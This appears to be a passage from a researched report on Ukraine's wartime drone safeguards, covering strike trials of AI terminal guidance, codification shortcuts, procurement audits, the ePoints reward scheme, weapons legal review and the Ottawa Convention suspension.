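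2. Engineers decide whether new software is enough or the drone needs different parts. Some of them do this work close to the front.
3. Soldiers try the new version, either on a test range or in combat. Drone operators also sit on official evaluation commissions, where they have a decisive say in whether a system is ready to buy.
4. The manufacturer ships the new version, and the Russians start looking for a way to defeat it.

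Researchers from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, documented two-month cycles from identifying a need at the front to mass-producing a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Software development is faster. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that entirely new capabilities had appeared within weeks and been added to drones already in use.

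Terminal guidance is a good example. When jammers cut the pilot's link in the last few hundred metres, developers wrote software that could hold a target without the link, then extended the distance at which it could lock on. This took several manufacturers and more than one cycle. But crews could see each failure, because the picture broke up and the drone missed, and they had good reason to complain.

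### The strike trials of September 2026

In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1 announced the first large trial of terminal guidance in which every company faced the same task and criteria. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням* (2026) reports that seven companies entered multirotor drones larger than ten inches that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed and received recommendations for purchase.

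A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If it locks onto a target at that distance and a jammer reaches 250 metres, the pilot has nine seconds to call off the attack before losing the link. The 500-metre threshold is therefore useful, though it is only half the average that CSIS reported from combat. It is also harder to keep a lock on a moving vehicle than on a parked one.

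Three flights are weak evidence of reliability. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each flight, its chance of at least two hits in three is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Hit rate per flight | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% |

If each of the seven drones hits its target 75 percent of the time, about six should pass, so the result fits the 70 to 80 percent success rates CSIS gives for guided drones. But a drone that misses half the time still has an even chance of being recommended. The ministry wanted the trial to help it buy the best systems as fast as possible, so a rough filter may be good enough, because repeated misses will soon show up at the front.

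The published criteria count only hits. They do not measure how often a drone locked on to the wrong object, or require it to tell a Russian vehicle from a civilian or Ukrainian one. If the target was the only vehicle in view, software that pursues any vehicle would have passed. The ministry may have tested recognition separately and kept the results secret, which would be sensible, since Russia could use them to design decoys. On the public evidence, though, a company could earn a recommendation without showing that its drone can avoid attacking the wrong target.

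The ministry's description of the final attack as "fully autonomous" is also ambiguous. The drones had to "detect and lock on" to the vehicle, but there was only one vehicle to attack, so it hardly matters whether a pilot marked it or the software picked it. The ministry added that a person decides on the use of force. In combat, that could mean confirming the target on a screen, as with terminal guidance, or only launching the drone towards it, as with an autonomous weapon.

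Ukrainian units were already using AI guidance in combat before the trial, and the number of hits with it had grown tenfold since January, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026). A cautious buyer would have run the common test before widespread use. Still, the ministry introduced a stricter and more uniform test in the fifth year of the war, which is a problem for the claim that the war is eroding safeguards. The reason seems to be practical. Units could compare one or two guidance systems by word of mouth, but with dozens on the market, the ministry needed some way to choose.

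*Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the trials and the use of the drones in battle as an incident because the drones kill people. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The classification is little help for judging safety because it doesn't distinguish a drone that hits a Russian armoured vehicle from one that hits a bus.

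### A ballistic missile registered as a drone

The FP-7, a ballistic missile from the Ukrainian company Fire Point, is a modified counterpart of the 48N6 missile used by the S-300 air-defence system. On 2 December 2026 Colonel Serhii Musiienko, who commands Ukraine's missile forces and artillery, told reporters that the FP-7 had been codified as an unmanned aerial vehicle. This was meant to speed up its authorisation and make components easier to supply, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Codifies FP-7 Ballistic Missile as UAV, Mass Production Yet to Begin* (2026). The supply advantage may come from the looser import rules and tax exemptions that Ukraine introduced for drones in 2023.

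Classing the missile as a drone has some basis because it flies without a pilot, but the government created the short procedure for weapons that are cheap, numerous and quickly outdated. When a small FPV drone fails, it is usually just wasted, or at worst injures its crew. A ballistic missile that fails shortly after launch can drop a much larger warhead and a load of propellant on a Ukrainian village. The law based the amount of checking on the missile's category, not the damage it could do. Musiienko explained why the category was chosen but did not list the steps it avoided, so they may have been important checks or just paperwork.

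The missile did undergo testing, and the military has confirmed its use in combat, which Zelensky first announced on 1 October 2026. Ukraine was still using the older, full process, which the missile bypassed, for at least one other long-range weapon. On the day of Musiienko's briefing, Militarnyi reported that the Vilkha-M, a Ukrainian rocket system comparable to the American HIMARS, had completed state trials.

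It isn't clear that bypassing further review achieved much. Two months after the first announced strike, mass production had not begun, and the armed forces were still waiting for the quantities the manufacturer had promised. If the factory was the bottleneck, a few more months of review could have run alongside the preparations for production without delaying any missiles. A threatened state may give up a check because it seems to cause delay, even when the delay has another cause.

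### What combat reveals and what it hides

Supporters of Ukraine's approach have a strong case. No test range reproduces the jammers Russia is using in a given week, or a pilot who hasn't slept. If the enemy adapts within two months, a drone that goes through a one-year trial no longer works by the time it is approved. Delay also kills people, because a brigade waiting for drones has to send soldiers instead. Soldiers who will depend on a weapon judge it strictly, probably more strictly than the pre-war commissions did.

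Combat also provides far more flights than any trial can. Seven companies with three attempts each could make at most 21 flights. Even if no drone attacked the wrong object, the true error rate could be as high as 13 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without an error. Ukraine uses millions of drones, so in principle the front is the best place to find rare faults.

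But engineers can fix only the faults that somebody notices and reports. A crew sees when its drone misses, and it will hear about it if the drone hits a neighbouring Ukrainian unit. If software steers the drone into a civilian van after the link has failed, the pilot's screen is already blank, and the van's passengers, in a town under Russian occupation, can't report the strike to the manufacturer. If one guided strike in a thousand went wrong this way, 100,000 strikes would include a hundred such attacks, and the engineers would have received no request to fix the fault. The faults that crews report get fixed within weeks, so the software should get much better at hitting targets but might not get any better at avoiding civilians.

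Codification examines a model, not each batch, so it can miss defects that arise when a factory later switches to a cheaper battery or uses a bad lot of explosive. In November 2024 the defence ministry suspended the use of Ukrainian-made 120-millimetre mortar rounds after crews at the front reported malfunctions. The ministry suspected poor propellant or bad storage. The crews' reports led to a recall, but only after soldiers had relied on the rounds in battle.

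Checking batches before delivery needn't slow an army much. If 5 percent of a batch of 10,000 drones are defective, testing a random 60, or 0.6 percent of the batch, gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad drone. If only 1 percent are defective, the chance falls to 45 percent, so the method is better at catching bad factories than occasional mistakes. A safeguard that requires so little testing has a small *c* and should be worth keeping even when battlefield advantage is valued very highly. Yet the government gave up state quality control for drones in March 2026. Manufacturers and units may still test samples themselves, but a manufacturer wants to sell the batch, which makes it a poor substitute for an honest inspector.

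Military danger explains some of these cuts better than others. The first came after Russian columns had threatened Kyiv, and those of October 2023 to May 2024 came around the time of the shell shortage. The November 2026 reform came after Ukraine's position had improved. Fedorov justified the March reform by the need to halt the Russian advance and stay ahead in each technological cycle, but he also cited the industry's growth from seven drone manufacturers at the start of the invasion to more than 500. A ministry can station inspectors in seven factories, but covering 500 would take a great many engineers, so it would probably have looked for a lighter system even under less military pressure.

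The remaining checks give mixed support to the idea that armies protect their own soldiers first. In line with that idea, makers of explosives still have to prove that their products are safe, which mainly benefits the people who handle them, while the strike trials had no published test that would protect civilians. But drones can also explode in their pilots' hands, and since March the main assurance against that has been a certificate signed by the manufacturer.

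## Buying drones: spending controls and rewards for confirmed hits

Official approval makes a drone eligible for purchase, but someone still has to choose it, agree a price and pay. Ukraine overhauled these steps during the war too. Since August 2025, units that earn points by hitting Russian targets have been able to spend them on new equipment. The equipment includes FPV drones that officials have not codified, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*. A change in purchasing rules can therefore let weapons bypass a testing rule that is still in force.

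### Where units get their drones

Most state-bought drones still come through central contracts. The General Staff lists what the army needs, and the Defence Procurement Agency, part of the defence ministry, signs contracts with manufacturers. The State Service of Special Communications was another big buyer in 2023, when it received 30 billion hryvnias (about $800 million) for drones.

DOT-Chain Defence, an online ordering system, opened in July 2025. Units pick products from its catalogue, and the procurement agency signs the contracts and pays with state money. h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports that by November 2026 units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over 100 billion hryvnias (about $2.2 billion) through the system. Goods in stock took eight days on average and pre-orders took six weeks. The system supplied one in five of the drones the agency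 bought.

Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a separate catalogue. DOT-Chain Defence handles delivery and payment, so its 100 billion hryvnias probably include these orders. In RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів* (2026), Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said units had used points to buy about five billion hryvnias' worth of equipment a month since the spring. That is about $1.3 billion a year, nearly half the 2025 budget for attack drones, although units also use points to buy ground robots and jammers.

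From early 2025 the ministry also sent money directly to brigades, which bought drones themselves. Volunteer funds, the main source of FPVs early in the war, still fill gaps. UNITED24 Media argued that effective units no longer needed to crowdfund because they could earn their supplies, but a unit in a quiet sector, or one that has just lost its best pilots, can't earn much.

On 30 June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a guaranteed monthly supply of drones called the "Basic level". He said supply was still uneven between brigades, which made operations hard to plan, according to DSnews's *Міноборони запроваджує нову програму забезпечення військових дронами* (2026). Deliveries were to start in July with radio and fibre-optic FPVs, small quadcopters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft and light medium-range attack drones. Units still choose models through DOT-Chain Defence, but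 get a similar model if their choice is out of stock. Manufacturers get a forecast of demand for the next six to twelve months.

| Channel | Who chooses the drone | Who pays | Reported delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central contract | General Staff and procurement agency | Procurement agency | Depends on the contract |
| DOT-Chain Defence | Unit | Procurement agency | 8 days from stock, 6 weeks on pre-order |
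| Brave1 Market | Unit, using points | Procurement agency | 10 days on average in August 2025 |
| Basic level | Unit, within a guaranteed amount | The state | Monthly |
| Brigade's own funds | Unit | Unit, with state money | Depends on the seller |
| Volunteers | Unit and donors | Donors | Depends on the fund |

### Tenders, prices, profits and parts

Within days of the invasion in February 2022, the government let defence buyers sign contracts without competitive tenders. This fits the danger explanation well, because a tender takes weeks and Russian columns were approaching Kyiv. Competition has only partly returned for drones. In 2026 Fedorov ordered the General Staff to specify drones by technical characteristics rather than manufacturer, and to use a ranking based on combat results, according to razomua.media's *Ministry of Defense UAV ranking*. Several companies can then compete for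 an order that would previously have named one of them.

Ukraine resumed publishing some prices sooner. In January 2023 journalists revealed that the defence ministry was paying 17 hryvnias per egg, more than twice the price in Kyiv shops. Parliament soon required the ministry to publish what it paid for food, clothing and other non-lethal goods. Weapon prices understandably stayed secret, because a price list would help Russia work out how many drones Ukraine could afford. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice overpriced drones.

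The government kept its limit on profits but raised it for drones in 2023, letting manufacturers earn up to 25 percent of their costs. This was probably sensible, because a company that can keep little profit has little money to develop its next model. But a limit based on costs still gives companies a reason to let costs grow. A company can earn up to $100 on a drone that costs $400 to make, but only $75 if it cuts that cost to $300.

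Rules on the origin of parts could protect Ukraine from a foreign supplier that stops deliveries or tampers with electronics. The points scheme requires a Ukrainian manufacturer, which restricts where the drone is made but not where its motors and chips come from. Ukraine's drone industry still depended on Chinese components in 2025. The Basic level also covers "mavics", the soldiers' word for small quadcopters like those of the Chinese firm DJI, so the state can apparently supply Chinese drones. A strict ban would be very dangerous, because the army would lose many of its drones until someone else could make the parts.

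### What auditors found

The worst documented failures come from central purchasing. In September 2026 The New York Times published details of secret audits by Ukraine's State Audit Service and the defence ministry's own audit unit, which had examined the procurement agency's work in 2024 and 2025. Meduza's *Unpublished audits obtained by The New York Times* (2026) summarises the findings:

- Ukraine lost about $1.2 billion in 2024 to fraud, waste and mismanagement in weapons purchasing.
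- About $126 million of losses came from rejecting better offers and overpaying.
- Eighteen companies won new contracts after failing to fulfil earlier ones. Six of them had not fulfilled a single contract.
- One company delivered none of the 600 specialised drones it had promised. It then received an order for 1,950 more and delivered 50 of them on time.

These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and the $1.2 billion combines theft with honest mistakes, so it isn't a measure of corruption. But the waste left the army with less to fight with. The $126 million alone would have bought 315,000 FPV drones at $400 each.

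Finance.ua's *Майже 350 млрд грн невідповідностей* reports a much larger sum, nearly 350 billion hryvnias' worth of irregularities that the Accounting Chamber, parliament's auditor, found in defence purchasing. An irregularity is not necessarily a loss. If officials buy a billion hryvnias' worth of good shells with one document missing, auditors may count the whole billion.

Criminal cases involve smaller sums and have not established guilt. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office have finished investigating the alleged embezzlement of 254 million hryvnias (about $6 million) in the State Service of Special Communications' purchase of more than 5,000 drones in 2023, according to Radio Svoboda's *НАБУ і САП завершили розслідування щодо розтрати 254 мільйонів гривень*. Investigators had first put the loss at 90 million hryvnias. ForUA's *Дрони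 для ЗСУ купували дорожче на 90%* (2026) reports that they named five suspects, including two of the service's officials, and allege that the service paid up to 90 percent too much. The alleged loss is less than one percent of the service's money for drones in 2023.

In July 2026, the Prosecutor General's Office was in the early stages of investigating a potentially much bigger case, the alleged misappropriation of nearly seven billion hryvnias (about $155 million) in drone purchases, Radio Svoboda reported. In April, police said they had uncovered a scheme to steal and sell drones that the Army of Drones project had given to soldiers. If that allegation is true, an audit that stops at delivery would have missed the theft.

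### Points for confirmed hits

The Army of Drones Bonus programme awards units points, often called ePoints, for confirmed hits. The cabinet sets the point values and has changed them repeatedly. In spring 2025 a unit earned six points for killing a soldier and 20 for damaging a tank, UNITED24 Media reported. Destroying a tank earned 40, according to Politico's *Points for kills* (2025). By August a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, a drone commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) lists the point values for human targets that autumn.

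| Target | Points reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Infantryman killed or wounded | 6, then 12 from September |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank destroyed | 40, then 8 |
| Mobile rocket system destroyed | Up to 50, depending on calibre |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 |

The values later became secret, but an infantryman still seemed to be worth 12 points in May 2026 and a drone pilot twice as much, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Units now also earn points for reconnaissance, for using robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and for confirmed hits by snipers and mobile air-defence crews.

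To claim a hit, a unit needs at least two videos. The attack drone's video ends at impact, so the second usually comes from a surveillance drone that films the result. The unit uploads them to the Delta battlefield system, and Brave1 checks them and credits the points. According to hi-tech.ua's *Ukrainian military will be able to exchange hitting targets points for drones*, the State Service of Special Communications both checked results and handed over the drones until 2025. Now Brave1 checks hits and the procurement agency pays for equipment, which makes it harder for one dishonest office to invent a hit and profit from it. But Brave1 also promotes the companies whose sales depend on those points, so it has some incentive to credit hits generously.

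Spending has risen fast. Units ordered 22,000 items worth over one billion hryvnias in the first weeks of the new system, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine in *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that in less than a year more than 400 units had ordered items worth over 33 billion hryvnias, including more than 500,000 drones.

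### From one hit to three new drones

A point is worth about $115, based on figures that the National Guard's commander published in November 2026. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that Guard units had collected over 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million.

Suppose an FPV crew hits an infantryman, and the reward is still 12 points:

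1. The crew uploads its own video and one from a surveillance drone to Delta.
2. Brave1 confirms the hit and credits 12 points, worth about $1,380.
3. An authorised buyer in the unit orders three $400 FPVs on Brave1 Market and has about $180 worth of points left.
4. The manufacturer delivers the drones, typically about ten days after the order.
5. The manufacturer, the unit's commander and the procurement agency sign an acceptance certificate, and the agency pays.

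Ukraine's Ministry of Defence sets out this procedure in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. The ten days start with the order, so they don't include the wait for Brave1 to check the videos.

Whether the reward replaces all the drones a crew used depends on how many it needed for the hit. At a 15 percent success rate, a hit takes 6.7 drones on average, worth about $2,700, and the reward replaces only half of them. The crew breaks even at a 29 percent success rate. CSIS reported a 75 percent rate for guided drones, counting near misses. At that rate, the crew could pay up to $1,035 per drone and still replace all the drones it used.

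Units would therefore gain from AI guidance even if every hit earned the same number of points, but they also have an extra incentive to use it. Fedorov told the Guardian in November 2025 that the military was encouraging the use of drones whose AI recommends targets and controls the last moments of flight. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* later announced a multiplier for "innovative use" of unmanned systems, without naming AI or giving a rate. AI-guided hits probably earn more in at least some cases, but the size of the bonus isn't public.

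### What the points reward

Fedorov described the scheme as "a self-reinforcing cycle" in which units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill more infantry. A battalion commander said in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that some operators also receive cash for destroyed equipment, depending on their commanders. Cash is a more personal incentive because it goes to the pilot, while new drones go to the unit.

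Higher points for infantry seem to have increased Russian casualties, but casualties would probably have risen without them, which weakens the evidence. Drone units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and the Guardian attributed this partly to the doubled reward. The number of participating units was also growing, from 95 in August to 400 by early November. Russia was also sending more small infantry groups forward and pulling its vehicles back, which Hrytseniuk gave as the reason for changing the points.

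Vitaliy Deynega, who founded the Ukrainian military charity Come Back Alive, objects that crews now take their priorities from the points table instead of their commander. In a column quoted in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, he argued that crews earn nothing for stopping Russian troops from going around Pokrovsk, so they hunt whatever earns the most points. In dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*, another critic compared the scheme to boys playing football in the yard, where whoever gets the ball runs at the goal without thinking of passing.

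Commanders who spoke to the Guardian disagreed. Yuriy Fedorenko, whose Achilles regiment is among the top scorers, said that units sometimes attack low-value targets because the battle requires it. Andriy Poltoratskyi said that competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Both lead or promote successful units and would be unlikely to admit to chasing points. Still, a commander can order a crew to ignore the table, and the Basic level should make such orders easier to give because the unit will get drones next month anyway. Points for reconnaissance also address part of the criticism, since a unit can now earn points by passing a target to someone else.

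The video requirement limits false claims and gives units a reason to keep watching a strike. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar would have earned nothing if another drone had not filmed the results. But video can show a man lying still without showing whether he is dead, and the official casualty totals combine killed and wounded. ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026) gives the programme's totals for 2025, and the 240,000 figure is not a count of deaths alone.

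Capture is the clearest case of a reward for restraint. Capturing a soldier earns 120 points, while killing one earns 12, so an attempt to capture earns more on average if it is more than a tenth as likely to succeed as an attempt to kill. If a drone would kill the soldier three times out of four, capture needs a chance of success above 7.5 percent. Ukraine rewards capture because it needs Russian prisoners to exchange for its own. But capture takes longer, and Ukrainian soldiers may have to put themselves at risk to collect the prisoner.

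In a video from April 2026 described by The Washington Post, a Russian soldier notices an attack drone almost on top of him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The picture cuts out, and a second video shows his body. He may have been panicking rather than surrendering, and his running makes panic more likely. But the brigade submitted the videos for points, and a reviewer who checks only whether the target was hit would have no reason to ask whether he was surrendering.

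The government could try to reward caution by deducting points for mistakes. Suppose a unit gained 12 points for hitting a soldier and lost 120 for hitting a civilian. It would score better by holding fire whenever the chance that the target was a civilian exceeded about 9 percent. But the penalty would fail as long as units chose which videos to submit, because crews wouldn't upload their mistakes. Reviewers would need all the footage, or at least a random sample of it.

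Selecting for confirmed hits also skews the data available to train AI. Checked videos come with the target type, location and drone model, which makes them convenient for training target-recognition software. But videos of successful strikes show many Russian soldiers and few farmers, ambulances or attacks that a pilot rightly abandoned. Software trained mainly on these videos would learn what Russian soldiers look like, but much less about the people it could mistake for them. Developers can correct this by adding ordinary surveillance video, provided somebody labels the civilians in it.

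### Does buying by units select better drones?

The agency's record is a strong argument for letting units choose. A brigade that had waited in vain for 600 drones would not order 1,950 more from the same company. When units buy with points, the agency pays only after the unit's commander has signed for the goods. By contrast, some central deals involved large advances, and companies are still disputing at least $100 million paid in advance for one such deal that fell through.

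Purchases by military units also give manufacturers quick feedback. Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to see their drones' confirmed hits, points earned and rank, according to ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback* (2026). Total hits favour drones that many units already fly. A model that hits 10,000 times in 100,000 flights would rank above one that hits 5,000 times in 7,000, though the second hits about seven times as often per flight. The ministry says it combines these figures with data from other military systems when it plans central purchases, and flight records could correct this bias.

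Units' purchases are mildly reassuring. Ukrinform's *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market* (2026) reports that units ordered over 590,000 drones on Brave1 Market in the first nine months of 2026, and that interceptors were the most popular type. Interceptors protect Ukrainian civilians as well as troops. If the market only encouraged crews to hunt infantry, units would probably have bought more FPVs.

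The objection to decentralised buying is that units choose drones for results and have little reason to pay extra to protect civilians. If two drones hit equally often but one costs $50 more because its software checks for civilian vehicles, a unit spending points has a reason to buy the cheaper one. Its crew would pay more for software that recognises Ukrainian soldiers, or for a charge that doesn't explode while they handle it. So decentralised buying, like fault reports from crews, does little for civilians in occupied towns. Letting units buy uncodified FPVs makes the problem worse. The procurement agency checks the manufacturer beforehand, but a reliable company can still make a drone with poor target recognition.

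### Did useful controls survive?

The acceptance certificate takes a commander a few minutes and stops the state from paying for missing drones. This spending control probably helps the war effort more than it hinders it, so one might expect a threatened state to keep it, as Ukraine has.

Auditors continued to work through the war, but the agency kept signing contracts with companies that had failed to deliver, and it is unclear whether it acted on the findings. In the terms used earlier, this control was partly kept on paper. Acting on the audits would have put more drones at the front, so the pursuit of battlefield advantage can't explain any failure to do so. Corruption and poor administration are better explanations, and both were common in Ukrainian arms purchasing before 2022.

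Shortage may excuse some of the contracts. Seven of the ten largest contractors received new orders despite open criminal investigations, failures on earlier contracts or arrests of executives, but cutting off all seven at once might have left the army without ammunition. The Pavlohrad Chemical Plant kept winning large contracts after supplying thousands of defective mortar rounds, and few other factories may have been able to make such rounds. Shortage is a much weaker excuse for drone contracts, because there are hundreds of manufacturers to choose from, and it is no excuse where the agency turned down a better offer.

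The anti-corruption bureau and prosecutors regained their independence for a different reason. In July 2025 parliament placed both under the control of the prosecutor general. Thousands of Ukrainians protested, the European Union objected, and parliament reversed the decision nine days later. The military situation had hardly changed, but the war had made Ukraine dependent on foreign money, and that dependence helped to restore the safeguard.

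Donors and voters could apply that pressure because the vote was public. They couldn't do the same with the procurement audits, because the government kept them secret until a newspaper obtained them. Some secrecy was justified, since the documents could show Russia which factories to bomb. But officials could have removed names and locations and still disclosed that a supplier had received a second, larger order although it had delivered nothing.

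## Legal limits on weapons, on who may fire them and on personal data

Ukraine's government can rewrite its testing and purchasing rules by resolution. The law of war is harder to change because much of it rests on treaties, and the other parties can object. Ukraine nevertheless tried in 2025 to set aside the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. This is the clearest case in the war of a formal safeguard being dropped.

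### What the law asks of a drone crew

Three duties matter most to a drone crew. *Distinction* allows it to attack soldiers and military objects but not civilians or their property. *Proportionality* requires it to call off an attack on a lawful target if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires it to do whatever is feasible to spare civilians, such as choosing another moment or a smaller charge. An army truck parked at a market is a lawful target, but a crew that could hit it on an empty road five minutes later should usually wait.

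These duties predate drones, and the treaties don't explain how to apply them to software. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2025) is meant to explain this to Ukrainian units. Two lawyers from the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces wrote it with two academics, after consulting the defence ministry. Under the guidelines, crews should confirm a target from two independent sources where feasible and hold off if they doubt its status. Autonomous drones must stay under meaningful human control during both target selection and attack. Units must keep them out of densely populated areas except in cases of "imperative military necessity".

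The guidelines recommend that an autonomous drone that loses contact should return to base, shut down or neutralise itself. This is hard to reconcile with the army's use of terminal guidance, which is meant to let a drone continue its attack after losing contact. The recommendation doesn't cover an FPV drone whose pilot has marked the target, because the guidelines, like the American directive, don't count it as autonomous. But under the checklist for all drones, crews should also watch for civilians throughout the attack and be ready to suspend it, which a pilot whose link fails nine seconds before impact can't do. A superior commander can, however, authorise a launch without every point on the checklist being confirmed.

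The guidelines are advisory, and they acknowledge that the armed forces lack clear regulations on using these systems. Still, they are mild evidence against the erosion claim, because the branch that most wants better drones helped write restrictions on them during the war.

Ukraine has also tightened its rules for taking prisoners. In a voluntary 2024 report on the law of war, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a single procedure for capturing enemy soldiers, which usually starts with using a drone to check that the surrender is genuine. The ministry adds that United Nations monitors recorded a significant fall in violations during capture after the full-scale invasion began. Ukraine wants prisoners to exchange, so this safeguard brings a benefit that many others don't.

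In 2024 Ukraine ratified the Rome Statute and became a member of the International Criminal Court, a riskier step for a country at war. It limited the risk by declaring that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens. That declaration is consistent with wanting the court mainly for Russian crimes.

### Does anyone review new weapons?

Under the treaty rule reproduced in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This check, called a weapons review, differs from a technical test because a weapon can work perfectly and still be illegal. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty is one of the few in the law of war that also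 apply in peacetime.

Soviet Ukraine ratified the protocol in 1989, but in 2024 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine was still developing a systematic procedure. Its Legal Department reviewed weapons case by case in the meantime. The planned procedure had these parts:

1. A commission made up of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist would check whether a treaty banned the weapon outright.
2. It would then look for treaties that restricted its use, such as the rules on incendiary weapons.
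3. Finally it would test the weapon against general principles such as distinction.
4. The commission could reject the weapon or approve it with limits on how soldiers use it.

The ministry expected to adopt the necessary legal act by the end of 2024. It probably missed that date by a long way, since the Government of Ukraine's *Information of Ukraine*, a 2026 report to the United Nations on law-of-war measures, lists no such act, although it lists an order on collecting biological samples from police officers. The gap seems to be older than the invasion, so wartime danger can't have caused it, though the war may have delayed a fix.

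The ministry has published one example of a review. In 2024 its lawyers examined three anti-infantry explosive charges, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200. They concluded that the mine ban did not cover the charges as long as a soldier set them off by remote control and nobody could fit a victim-triggered detonator. The review affected what the army could use because it made the charges' legality depend on a design feature.

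No comparable review of an AI-guided drone is public. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification procedure, testing, changes in technical conditions, sample documents* lists five documents that manufacturers submit for codification, and a legal review isn't among them. The Geneva Call guidelines only recommend a legal review before an autonomous drone goes into combat, although the treaty makes it a duty. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* is more favourable, reporting that Brave1 assesses every project for compliance with the law of war and has legal experts among its evaluators. This may catch an obviously illegal idea, but a drone can reach the front without Brave1's help.

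States seldom publish weapons reviews, so the lack of public ones doesn't prove that Ukraine has skipped them. An ordinary FPV drone also raises few legal questions, since a pilot controls it and its charge is often a standard munition. The software is harder to review because a reviewer would need to know how often it mistakes a civilian van for an army truck, and the public strike trials of September 2026 did not measure that.

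Constant updates make the problem worse. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* argues that a state may need a fresh review when soldiers modify a weapon it has already adopted. If each of the 70 or so AI-guided systems in Ukrainian use changed once a month, a commission would face about 840 versions a year, or 16 a week. In April 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought lawyers, officers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how to review weapons that never reach a final version, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026).

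The workload looks more manageable if the commission reviews only changes that matter legally, such as a new target-recognition model, which affects whom a drone can attack. It would not need to review a new radio frequency, which has no such effect. Officials could also do the legal work during the ten working days they already have for codification. The review would then be a small burden, and fear of defeat would be a poor reason for leaving the procedure unfinished.

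### Leaving the mine ban during a war

An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon. It explodes under whoever steps on it, whether soldier or child. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans such mines but permits charges that a person sets off, so in effect it requires human approval for one kind of weapon.

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005. It announced it would withdraw, then said within three weeks that it would suspend the convention instead.

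| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 June | Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal |
| 15 July | Parliament voted for suspension and Zelensky signed the law |
| 17 July | The suspension began, by Ukraine's account |
| 21 July | The United Nations passed Ukraine's notice to the other parties |
| 15 October | The Swiss government decided to object |
| December | The parties concluded that the treaty doesn't allow suspension |

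No member of parliament voted against the suspension. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* reports 305 votes in favour and 40 abstentions, while Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports 299 in favour. According to Bereziuk, the suspension is to last until Russia's armed aggression has completely stopped.

The foreign ministry gave inequality as its reason for withdrawing. *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025) reports the ministry's statement that Ukraine had faithfully kept the treaty and that the ban now unjustly limited its ability to defend itself. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The formal notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), is a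 single sentence that cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, without naming an article.

Ukraine probably switched from withdrawal to suspension because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. Under Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal is delayed until the conflict ends. The convention has no clause on suspension.

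In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), international law professor Robert Kolb examines whether Ukraine can suspend the treaty. One could argue that a state allowed to withdraw may also take the milder step of suspending, but the suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, including the wait for the end of the war. Since Ukraine's suspension is supposed to last only as long as Russia's aggression, it would take effect at about the time it was due to end.

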